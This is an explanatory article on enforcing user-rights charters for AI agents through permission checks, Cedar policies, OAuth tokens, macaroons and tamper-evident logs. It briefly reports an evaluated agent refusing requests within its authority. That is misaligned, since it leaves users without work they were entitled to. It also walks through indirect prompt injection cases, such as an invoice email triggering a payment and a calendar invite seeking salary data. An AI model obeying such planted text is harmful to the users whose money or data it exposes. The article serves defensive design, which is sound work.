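# Enforcing User-Rights Charters for AI Agents in Software: Permission Tokens, Revocation and Tamper-Evident Logs

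## What it takes to enforce a user's rights in software

A user-rights charter for AI agents sets out what people may expect when an AI system acts for them. The term covers texts including laws, technical standards, contracts and civil-society proposals, and no single standard document has that name. Three promises matter most for software: the agent stays within the limits the user set, the user can withdraw permission, and the user can see what the agent did.

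An agent here is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that acts on other systems by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software with a description the model can read, such as a program that sends mail, reads files or charges a card. Users can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may send a wrong payment before they can stop it.

An agent's operator, the organisation that configures and runs it, can promise good conduct in a policy and try to live up to it. Enforcement in software also requires a system that blocks breaches, or at least leaves evidence of them that the user can find, even when the model errs or the operator would prefer otherwise. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources with a similar standard in mind, namely that every consequential action should be traceable to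 a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all of this from end to end.

### The path of a tool call

One of their worked examples is a travel assistant. A user types "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday", and the request passes through five layers before a credit card is charged.

1. The user holds the authority, since the money and the trip are theirs. They lend some of it to the agent. The loan is the grant, and its limits (one flight, Tokyo, Tuesday, at most $1,500) are its scope.
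2. The operator chose the model, connected the tools and supplied the credentials that open them. It may also forbid things that the user asks for.
3. The orchestrator, which is the main agent, splits the request into steps and hands the search and the payment to a sub-agent. Passing on authority in this way is delegation.
4. The sub-agent searches, finds a fare of $847 and proposes a call to the payment tool, with the amount, the card and the airline filled in.
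5. The payment service checks the credential that came with the call and charges the card.

The sub-agent's model only produces text in a fixed format, and an ordinary program around it reads that text and calls the payment system. Before the program makes the call, other software can inspect the request and refuse it. A component that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect is called an enforcement point.

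By the time the call reaches the payment service, much of the user's request may be missing. The service receives a valid credential, an amount and a merchant, but not the details about Tokyo and Tuesday, which remain in the conversation. Surapani and colleagues found that current mechanisms partly help. The service can identify the calling program, and some credentials can cap the amount. But they found no standardized way to carry the chain of delegation from the user to the sub-agent, to turn "cheapest flight" into permission to charge exactly $847, or to revoke the payment authority if the user cancels halfway.

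A user's limits can be lost even when the policy records them correctly. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the case of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice only. The policy records both restrictions, but the system then issues a credential that means only "may send mail". The mail service validates that credential correctly, yet it would also deliver the summary to Bob because the credential contains neither restriction.

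It gets worse if the limits exist only as words addressed to the model. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider a user who gives an agent their card details and tells it to keep to a budget. The budget then holds for as long as the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it out of doing so. If instead a booking service stores the card and enforces a spending limit, the ceiling no longer depends on the model at all. (Whether the flight is any good still does.)

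Training models to rank an operator's instructions above text from a web page reduces the number of unauthorized actions they propose, and Surapani and colleagues consider this a useful first filter. They argue that neither a prompt nor a trained disposition can serve as the enforcement point, because each works only with some probability and an attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. That risk may be tolerable when the harm is a bad sentence in a summary, but not when it is an unauthorized bank transfer.

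The operator's own policy has the same weakness. An operator may promise in its privacy notice that an assistant reads only the calendar. But if the credential on the operator's server also opens the mailbox, the user has to trust whoever has access to that server not to read the mail.

### Authentication, authorization and the confused deputy

Most of the ideas needed to better enforce users' rights are fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines *authenticate* as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and *authorize* as granting access to certain information. For agents, authorization also has to cover actions, such as paying or deleting. An agent can be authenticated without being authorized. For example, a payment service may have verified which program is calling and still have no permission to charge the card.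 The model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and it neither authenticates the agent nor authorizes the action.

The same 1975 paper contains two design principles that nearly all later work relies on. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The travel agent needs a flight search and one payment, but not access to the inbox. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. If a sub-agent can reach the mail tool by a route that skips the check, the limit on sending mail fails, however strict the check is for everyone else. A system that stores earlier approvals to avoid repeating checks must also update them when the authority changes, or a permission will keep working after it has been withdrawn.

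Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to start with no access and add permissions, because mistakes are then safer. They tend to block legitimate requests, which users complain about, rather than allow improper ones, which may go unnoticed for years.

Agents make this harder to apply. In conventional software, a reviewer can read the sequence of calls in the code before it runs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent composes its plan while it runs, from a context that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Nobody knows exactly which permissions the task will need when the user consents, so the easy course is to grant broad ones.

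Broad permissions can lead to a failure called the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from an incident in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

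The code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. But the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and could not indicate which of them a particular write relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon had programs that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Under that scheme the user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot choose it as the output.

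An agent is a deputy of this kind, and it is easier to confuse because its instructions and the material it reads arrive in the same stream of text. Surapani and colleagues trace one such failure. A user lets an agent summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent forwards the instruction to a finance sub-agent without passing on that the user had allowed only reading. The sub-agent has a valid payment credential, so the service accepts it and makes the payment. The attacker did this without a password, by sending an email. Planting instructions in material that an agent will later read is called indirect prompt injection.

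### Three jobs

Enforcing a charter requires preventing actions outside the permitted scope, withdrawing authority, and producing evidence. These tasks need different mechanisms, and a system can do one well but fail at another.

The enforcement point blocks actions that the user has not authorized. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarize the week's meetings. The grant only allows the agent to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent follows it and proposes a lookup in the personnel system, which the enforcement point refuses because the grant does not cover that system. The agent then proposes an email to the outside address, and the enforcement point refuses again because the grant does not cover sending. This is an illustration, not an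 experiment, but it shows that the enforcement point can block both actions by comparing them with the grant, without any software having to recognize the invitation as malicious.

Prevention therefore depends on how narrowly the user grants permission. If the user had allowed the assistant to send mail to anyone, the second refusal would have needed another basis, such as a rule about where the message's contents came from. Checking each call separately also misses the harm that can come from combining data. An assistant can combine a calendar, a location history and a contact list, each of which it is permitted to read, and infer something about the user that none of them discloses alone. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits such accumulation according to the task.

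Users need to be able to withdraw, or revoke, a permission because it can remain in force after the reason for granting it has gone. The task may end, the user may reconsider, or the agent may start behaving strangely. The effect of revocation depends on its timing. According to Zhou and Zhang, it can block future reads of a data source. Stopping a request that the agent has already submitted requires the cooperation of the service handling it, and information that has reached its recipient cannot be recalled.

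Evidence lets the user find out whether the other two jobs were done and gives them something to point to in a dispute, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. A useful record connects the action to the task the user approved, the limits in force at the time, and the decision to allow or refuse. Many organisations seem to be far from keeping such records. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify the finding with "if representative".

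### What a hash, a code and a signature prove

Permissions and records are data, which is easy to copy and edit. Three cryptographic tools make forgery or alteration detectable, and each proves something different.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) 2020 *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* requires that, for an approved function, it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash or two inputs that produce the same hash. Changing "$847" to "$947" in a record changes its hash, so someone who kept the original hash in a safe place can tell that the record was altered. But computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can alter the record can also compute a new hash and store it beside the record. NIST therefore advises against relying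 on a hash alone where an adversary might do this.

A *message authentication code* closes that gap with a secret key. The sender computes the code from the message and the key, and the receiver, who has the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. A match proves that the message has not changed and that it came from someone who holds the key. Because both sides can produce valid codes, a match does not prove which of them created the message. The method therefore works well between two machines that trust each other, but it gives neither one good evidence against the other.

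A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but not produce one. The recipient can therefore show the signed data to an outsider. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes this use of a signature as evidence to a third party that the claimed signatory generated it. Signatures take more computation than message authentication codes, but the extra computation is often worthwhile for a charter because the person who needs convincing may be a regulator or a judge.

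A valid signature proves only that data was signed with a particular key. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that a human understood and intended a particular effect, which they regard as an open problem. For example, a user may have signed a grant to book the cheapest flight, but the signature does not show that the user would have accepted two changes of plane and an overnight layover. It also does not show that a signed record is true.

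### Who might break the promise

How much protection a mechanism offers depends on whom the user needs protection from.

| Who may fail the user | How it happens | Which job guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken agent | It misreads the task or picks the wrong tool or recipient | Prevention, then withdrawal once someone notices |
| Hostile content that the agent reads | An email or web page carries instructions that the agent follows | Prevention, since the check applies to the action whatever prompted it |
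| A careless operator | It issues broad credentials or leaves a tool outside the check | Prevention at the service, where the service knows the user's limits; withdrawal; evidence |
| A self-interested operator | It widens the scope or ignores a withdrawal | Evidence it cannot rewrite; prevention and withdrawal at services it does not control |
| The keeper of the log | It deletes, alters or omits entries | Evidence that people outside the keeper's control can check |

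Most of the engineering has gone into the first two rows. The threat model in Surapani and colleagues includes careless users, outside attackers, compromised sub-agents, dishonest tool providers and insiders who issue overly broad credentials. It does not include an operator that acts against its own users. A charter has to address that threat, which is difficult because the operator commonly runs the enforcement point, holds the credentials and keeps the log. It matters a great deal who runs a check, because even one that reliably stops a confused agent does nothing against a company that can switch it off.

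Cryptography can make a log *tamper-evident*, meaning that a later change or deletion can be detected. Engineers often call such a log "immutable", but its keeper can still alter it. A keeper who has the only copy of the log and all its hashes can rewrite an entry, recompute every hash that depends on it, and present a record with no visible flaw. To expose the change, someone else must have something to compare the record with, and an earlier hash is enough.

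## Turning a charter's promises into rules a program can check

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* is probably the most detailed legal text on agents' duties to their users, but it is still a bill. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a discussion draft for comment on 29 June. Warner introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the commerce committee. It concerns agents that act for people on large online platforms, meaning those with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. The draft defines such an agent as one that the user has expressly authorized to act "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

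Under the draft, users must have an easy way to revoke a delegation. The agent must record its actions in real time and give the user those records on request. It may not pass its authority to another company's system unless the user has specifically allowed this, and it may not benefit itself at the user's expense. Users cannot waive these duties by contract or consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the act, and NIST would have 180 days to find or write technical standards for revocable credentials and auditable records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which analysed the bill as introduced, points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

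Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and Article 7(3) requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The right only partly covers AI agents, because it applies only where a company relies on consent as its legal basis, and it covers personal data but not, say, authority to spend money.

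The EU's AI Act is law too, but its rules on records and oversight do not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee and interrupt them. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to monitor them. In July 2026 the EU postponed all four articles to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, which according to the law firm Cooley include employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Papers from before the change still give August 2026. A train-booking assistant would probably belong to neither group. Article 12 also does not entitle users to read the logs, whose stated purposes are spotting risks and monitoring the system.

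To fill this gap, *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that people have a right to a complete, verifiable and tamper-evident record of every action an AI agent takes on their own hardware. Zhang argues that if people may see the data that others hold about them, they should also be able to see what agents did on their behalf. The proposal has no legal force, but Zhang, an independent researcher, has built a prototype that implements it.

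The *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, a voluntary standard from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, covers only financial products, but its rules for agents are unusually concrete. Under *Principle 6*, a user must explicitly authorize autonomous actions for a defined scope and duration. Open-ended permissions expire by default, and users can pause all autonomous activity without closing their account. They also get a near-real-time log of what the agent did, what triggered it and how much money was involved. The standard's makers explain in the newsletter Open Banker that they published evaluation procedures too, "because a principle no one can check is not a standard". They do not present it as a substitute for a certification body.

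A company could make any of these promises binding by writing it into the user's contract. But Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that expressly accepted duties of loyalty or care.

### From clause to rule

A program can check a clause when someone can specify five things: the actor, the action, the resource acted on, the condition under which the action is allowed, and the evidence that would later show the actor followed the rule. The condition may use only facts that the enforcement point can obtain at the time of the call, such as the time, the price or the recipient's address.

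| Clause | Actor | Action and resource | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation without the user's permission (AI AGENT Act draft) | The agent | Passing on authority that the user granted | A specific, unrevoked permission covers this recipient | The permission and a record of the handover |
| Withdrawal of consent (GDPR) | A company relying on consent | Using the personal data that the consent covers | The user has not withdrawn | Times of the withdrawal and of the last use |
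| Expiry by default (Consumer Reports) | The product | Any autonomous action | The period is still running, or the user has renewed it | Start, end and renewal dates |
| Access to records (AI AGENT Act draft) | The agent's provider | Handing over records of the agent's actions | The user has asked for them and has not had them deleted | The request and the reply |

The table needs numbers that the texts don't give. The draft calls for a mechanism to communicate revocations "promptly", and Consumer Reports wants permissions to lapse after "a defined period", so someone has to choose the number of seconds or days. If a company reads "promptly" as thirty days, a program can check the resulting rule, but the rule does little for the user.

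Some conditions depend on another institution's judgement. The draft bill allows delegation only to a party that owes the user the same duties, which no program can establish by inspecting a tool call. But the bill would also require agent providers to register with the FTC, and a program could check whether the recipient is registered. This check is weaker than the clause, since a registered provider can still break its duties.

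Policy software is also limited because it mostly just allows or blocks proposed actions. It can stop an agent from paying, but it cannot make a provider hand over records. Engineers can sometimes turn a duty into a precondition, for example by blocking each payment until the log has accepted an entry about it. The remaining duties need a deadline and someone to notice when the provider misses it.

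### A train journey as a set of rules

Suppose a user tells a travel assistant: "You may read my personal calendar and buy train tickets for at most 200 euros in total until Friday at 18:00. You may hand the payment to a sub-agent." A person would understand this at once, but a program needs details that the user left open. The deadline might apply only to the purchases, to calendar access as well, or to the journey itself. The 200 euros might or might not include booking fees.

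The rules below resolve these doubts cautiously. All permissions end on Friday 11 December 2026 at 18:00 Paris time (17:00 UTC), and a single total covers fees and both agents' spending. The rules are written in Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released as open source in 2023. A program called a policy engine receives a request naming a principal (the actor), an action and a resource, along with a "context" of further facts, and returns allow or deny.

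```
// Rule 1: read one calendar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"travel-assistant",
  action == Action::"readCalendar",
  resource == Calendar::"personal"
)
when { context.now < datetime("2026-12-11T17:00:00Z") };

// Rule 2: hand the payment to one sub-agent
permit (
  principal == Agent::"travel-assistant",
  action == Action::"delegatePayment",
  resource == Agent::"payment-helper"
)
when { context.now < datetime("2026-12-11T17:00:00Z") };

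// Rule 3: pay for train tickets, 200 euros in total
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"payForTicket",
  resource is TrainTicket
)
when {
  (principal == Agent::"travel-assistant" ||
    (principal == Agent::"payment-helper" && context.handedOver)) &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-11T17:00:00Z") &&
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.priceCents > 0 &&
  context.committedCents + context.priceCents <= 20000
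};
```

The engine denies any request that no rule permits, so the payment helper cannot read the calendar and neither agent can send mail. Rule 3 uses cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers, and it rejects negative prices because they would increase the remaining budget.

If the assistant buys a ticket for €120 on Tuesday, the engine refuses one for €90 on Wednesday, since the total of €210 would exceed the €200 limit. It allows one for €80, which brings the total to the limit. For each decision, the system should record the rule that applied, the price, the previous total and the time, so that the user can repeat the calculation later.

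If timetable searches pass through the engine, the rules also stop the assistant from looking up trains, which the user surely wanted. The user never mentioned searching, and no rule permits it. Somebody has to add that permission, and it is easy to permit too much.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and stores nothing between requests, so another component has to keep the running total. Suppose the user's agents have already spent €120 and two of them each propose a €60 ticket at the same moment. Cedar checks each request against a total of €120 and allows both, so the user pays €240. Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure with two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item. They recommend checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in a single indivisible step. A retry after a timeout also needs the same identifier as the original attempt, or the railway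 may sell the ticket twice. This is harder with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may change its plan after a timeout, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat of the first.

The rules also depend on accurate inputs. If the model supplies `priceCents`, it can report €20 for a €300 ticket when it is confused or manipulated. The price should come from the railway's own offer, and trusted code should decide whether the item is a train ticket or a gift voucher.

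Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives every effect they allow, α translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. Everything the system allows must be something the user allowed. A credential that means only "may charge this card" fails this condition, like the mail credential that left out Alice's name. The system may still refuse things that the user permitted, which prevents some useful work but breaks no limit. A program can check the condition if the policy and the tool descriptions use a simple enough logic, and if no action can bypass the checks.

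Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, is a common alternative that can do more inside a rule, such as adding up a list of past purchases. Cedar leaves out such features, which makes it easier for tools to prove things about a set of rules, for example that a new version permits nothing that the old one refused. Cedar seems the better choice for a charter, since users should not have to take an operator's word that an update left their limits intact.

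### Loyalty, purpose and fairness

Scope, spending limits, expiry, withdrawal and access to records can all go through this procedure, even if some numbers are missing. Loyalty is harder to turn into a rule. Suppose two tickets fit the grant, one for €62 and one for €79 on a later train, and the seller of the €79 ticket pays the agent's provider a commission. The Cedar rules allow either purchase. A rule could require the cheapest ticket, but the user may have good reasons to prefer the later train.

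Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that buyers weigh price and quality against considerations such as status and ethics, and that an agent may have to infer how a buyer balances them. When the agent gets this wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it made an honest mistake or favoured the provider. Records of the agent's actions would only partly help, because they would also need to show why it acted, and Goodman considers current explanations of a model's reasoning too unreliable for that.

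Rules about purpose are hard to check because the same action can serve different ends. The Warner draft bars an agent from using a person's data for advertising or behavioural profiling, but reading a calendar to plan a journey and reading it to build a profile start with the same call. Software can restrict where the data goes next, for instance by blocking transfers to advertising companies. In Cedar, this restriction would be a "forbid" rule, which overrides every permit and so suits duties that users cannot waive. The rule does not control what the provider does with data already on its own servers.

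Fairness often can't be judged from a single action. The principles Consumer Reports lists include a ban on discriminatory outcomes, including indirect ones. One refused loan may look reasonable by itself, and a discriminatory pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions across groups of people. An enforcement point that handles only one user's requests cannot make that comparison.

Greenwood tried to make loyalty testable anyway, in an evaluation that the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned. The evaluation replaces the general duty with specific ones in a contract, such as disclosing any payment from a vendor that influenced a recommendation. A second file lists the user's authorizations, including spending limits and approved vendors. Greenwood gave these duties to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and tested it in 47 scenarios, 40 with consumers and 7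 with businesses. Seven fixed programs checked clear-cut matters, such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm, and a language model judged whether the whole response met the duties.

The agent offered the chance to confirm in all 47 scenarios. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses (82.5%) and all 7 business ones. The agent's perfect score on conflicts of interest is based on only three scenarios, and an agent that failed half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. In one unexpected kind of failure, the agent was so cautious about exceeding its authority that it refused requests within it. Greenwood does not yet know how much the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, and the scenarios were curated rather than sampled from real use.

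Specific duties seem to make disloyalty easier to test for. But the evaluation grades behaviour in prepared scenarios and cannot stop a disloyal purchase in a live system.

### Who writes the rules

The travel grant needed three rules for one errand, and few users will write rules in Cedar. The operator or an expert could instead write fixed rules in advance, which people can review and test before any agent runs. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that fixed rules suit software with few purposes but fail for general agents. An agent should be able to delete email when the user wants to clear out the trash, but not when they asked for a summary, so a rule that always permits or always forbids deletion will be wrong in one of these cases.

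Another option is to let users choose, through settings or through prompts while the agent works. Consumer Reports asks for the most privacy-protective settings as the default, with a separate opt-in for each feature. Too many prompts cause approval fatigue, where people approve without reading or grant broad permissions to make the prompts stop. Zhou and Zhang suggest asking again only when an action leaves the scope of an earlier decision. Under the travel grant, the assistant could read the calendar ten times without asking, but would have to ask before buying a €210 ticket.

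A language model can also derive rules from the task. In Conseca, a system built by Tsai and Bagdasarian at Google, a model writes a policy for each user request and gives a plain-language reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy and refuses any that it doesn't allow. The model receives only the request and information that the developer trusts, such as file names and the user's address list. It never receives the text of emails, so an attacker cannot widen the policy by sending one. This protection isn't absolute, because the developer decides what to trust and, as Tsai and Bagdasarian note, even an email address is long enough to hold an instruction.

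In one Conseca example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting mail and allows sending it only from Alice, to an address at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line. The reason given for the rule is narrower, because it requires the recipient to be a colleague on her address list. A user who approved the reason would be approving less than the rule permits. Conseca relies on experts, perhaps automated ones, to catch such mismatches.

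Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 email and file-handling tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average over five trials. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, 12.0 under Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that allowed no changes. The agent failed some tasks under Conseca because Conseca refused steps the agent relied on that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it. The travel rules have the same flaw when they block the timetable search.

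The experiment also included a planted email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked this in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails requested. So Conseca did about as well as the permissive policy on useful work and stopped an action that the permissive policy allowed. But the experiment used only one planted message and a small set of invented tasks, and it did not measure how many approval prompts such policies would save.

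*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar design for coding agents, called CapScope. The system predicts the scope before any text from the code repository or output from a tool is available. The host program checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive authority only from within that ceiling. Fixing the ceiling early keeps hostile text out of the decision, but the system has to anticipate what the agent will discover during the task. Surapani and colleagues add that the task itself can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may lead to a broader scope than the user intended.

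MiniScope derives permissions from the agent's plan instead. Many online services divide access into named scopes under OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without the password. Some scopes include others. For example, permission to edit a calendar may include permission to read it. MiniScope uses these relations and a weight for each permission to calculate which set covers the plan with the lowest total weight.

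However, "least privilege" may not identify a single set of permissions. One sufficient set might let the agent read every calendar, and another might let it read one calendar and the contact list. Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on the weights someone assigned. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its best answer is unique. It also notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for excessive use of privileges, discards cases where reviewers find the contrast between privilege levels ambiguous. Scores on that benchmark therefore cover the easier comparisons.

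A minimal set of permissions for a plan can still be excessive if the plan needs more access than the task does. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes approved records locally with one that fetches a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the user's task doesn't require the extra access. They propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan π such that A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the authority the plan requires and G is the authority the user has already granted. The agent asks for more only if it finds no such plan.

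The last approach is to predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) collected people's decisions about sharing data in written scenarios, then gave a language model a few of each person's past choices and had it predict others. The model was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on high-confidence predictions, but using only those left other decisions unpredicted. Even a little more history per person improved the results substantially.

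At 85.1% accuracy, a user with twenty such decisions a week would get about three wrong answers. A wrong refusal is annoying, but a wrong approval may disclose something the user cannot take back. Surapani and colleagues argue for measuring false refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and note that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

Consumer Reports' standard forbids a product from widening an agent's authority by inference from the user's behaviour, so even an accurate prediction would not count as permission under it. Automatically approving actions based on the user's past choices would break this rule. A financial product that followed the standard could still use predictions to refuse actions or to decide which questions to ask first, but it would have to ask the user before extending the agent's authority.

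## Issuing permission tokens that can be narrowed but not widened

The services that sell tickets and store calendars need a way to apply the rules for the train journey. If the calendar, the ticket shop and both agents run on one server, that server can keep the grant as a row in its database and look it up at every call. The record never leaves the server, so this takes no cryptography, and changes to the row take effect immediately. Issuing a token in this setup would only add the risk that someone steals it.

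More often, one company hosts the calendar, a railway sells the tickets, and a third firm runs the payment sub-agent. These companies can't read the operator's database, and the railway has little reason to trust it. They could all consult one shared service before each action. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe such a system, which stores delegations as links in a graph and evaluates their conditions at each request. For example, a condition might let an employee's agent read her mail only from inside the company network. But every participant has to be able to reach the service and accept its answers.

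The other option is to send the permission with the request, in a token that each service can check for itself. Tokens suit agents that work across several companies, but as Ibrahim and Li point out, a token's contents stay fixed once issued. A token for 200 euros stays valid for that amount until it expires or somebody withdraws it, even if the user's plans have changed.

### OAuth tokens and their extensions

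Most online services already issue permission tokens through OAuth. To connect an app to their calendar, a user logs in at an *authorization server*, usually run by the calendar company, and approves the access the app requests. The authorization server then gives the app an *access token*. The app attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks it before responding.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, adopted OAuth as an optional layer, but many tool servers seem to have gone without any protection. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found no authentication on any of them.

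In basic OAuth, the token's scope is a list of words such as "calendar.read". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, an internet standard, explain that such words are sufficient for "read my profile" but not for "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their standard lets an app request structured *authorization details* instead. The ticket-buying part of the travel grant might look like this:

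```
{
  "type": "train_ticket_purchase",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "limit": { "currency": "EUR", "total": "200.00" },
  "until": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The railway would define this type and decide which fields it may contain. Under the standard, an authorization server must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. If it ignored a misspelled "limit" instead, it would issue a token with no limit. An app can still request too much by accident, because a single entry that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. An app that wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

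Suppose the assistant holds this token and needs to give the payment helper a narrower one. It can use token exchange, standardised in *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), by sending its token to the authorization server and requesting the narrower one. The new token can support impersonation, where the helper appears to the railway as the party it acts for, or delegation, where the token also identifies the helper. A charter should require delegation, since otherwise the railway's records cannot show which agent bought the ticket. Even then the records may be hard to compare, because existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent the acting party, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026).

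Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server at every handover. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposal for delegation among agents, criticises this as slow. The delay probably matters little to a travel assistant, since the two model calls in one of Prakash's tests took more than a second each. A better objection is that no agent can delegate anything when the authorization server is down, and each company typically runs its own server. However, involving the server in every handover also allows it to refuse one.

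Ordinary access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. The OAuth extension DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) ties a token to a key. The app creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the app signs a short statement containing the web address, the type of request and the time. A thief who copies the token from a log file can't sign that statement without the private key.

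These extensions make tokens more precise and harder to steal, but they don't let the assistant narrow a token by itself. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) identifies this as the main gap for agents. OAuth access tokens are often JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). The issuer signs the whole content of a JWT, so any edit breaks the signature. An assistant that can't reach the authorization server therefore has to delegate either all of its authority or none.

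### A macaroon for the train journey

A *macaroon* is a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced it in *Macaroons* (2014) as a safer alternative to the browser cookie. It uses HMAC, a common message authentication code built from a hash function. Someone who sees the code can't work out the key that produced it.

Suppose the railway issues a macaroon for the ticket purchase. It picks a secret key K, which it keeps to itself, and an identifier, "grant-58". It then calculates a chain of signatures in which each result becomes the key for the next step:

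```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant-58")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action: pay for train ticket")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "spend at most 200 euros")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "before 11 Dec 2026, 17:00 UTC")
```

The assistant receives the identifier, the three restrictions in plain text, and the last signature, s3. It doesn't receive K or the earlier signatures.

To give the payment helper a smaller allowance, the assistant adds a line and calculates one more step:

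```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "spend at most 80 euros")
```

It passes on the identifier, all four restrictions and s4, and keeps s3 to itself. The railway doesn't need to hear about this.

When the helper tries to buy a ticket, the railway starts from K, repeats the calculation through all four restrictions, and compares the result with s4. If they match, it checks that the purchase meets every restriction. A first ticket for €75 passes. One for €90 is within the €200 limit but exceeds the €80 limit, so the railway refuses it.

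Suppose hostile text has taken over the helper, which tries to remove the €200 limit. If it deletes that line, the railway's calculation goes directly from s1 to the deadline and produces a different final signature. The helper would need s1 to compute that signature, and it cannot derive s1 from s4 because HMAC can't be reversed. The assistant can't remove the line either, since it only has s3. Changing 200 to 500 fails for the same reason. The helper can add "spend at most 500 euros", but this has no effect because the lower limits still apply.

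Removing the €80 limit would take s3. The helper doesn't have it, provided the assistant really kept it back.

Unlike other formats, macaroons therefore don't require a check that the new permission is smaller than the old one. Every condition in a macaroon must hold, so adding one can never allow more. *CAPMAS* uses this property in a chain of agents. An orchestrator restricts its macaroon to project data and passes it to a manager agent, which adds "read only" before passing it to a database agent.

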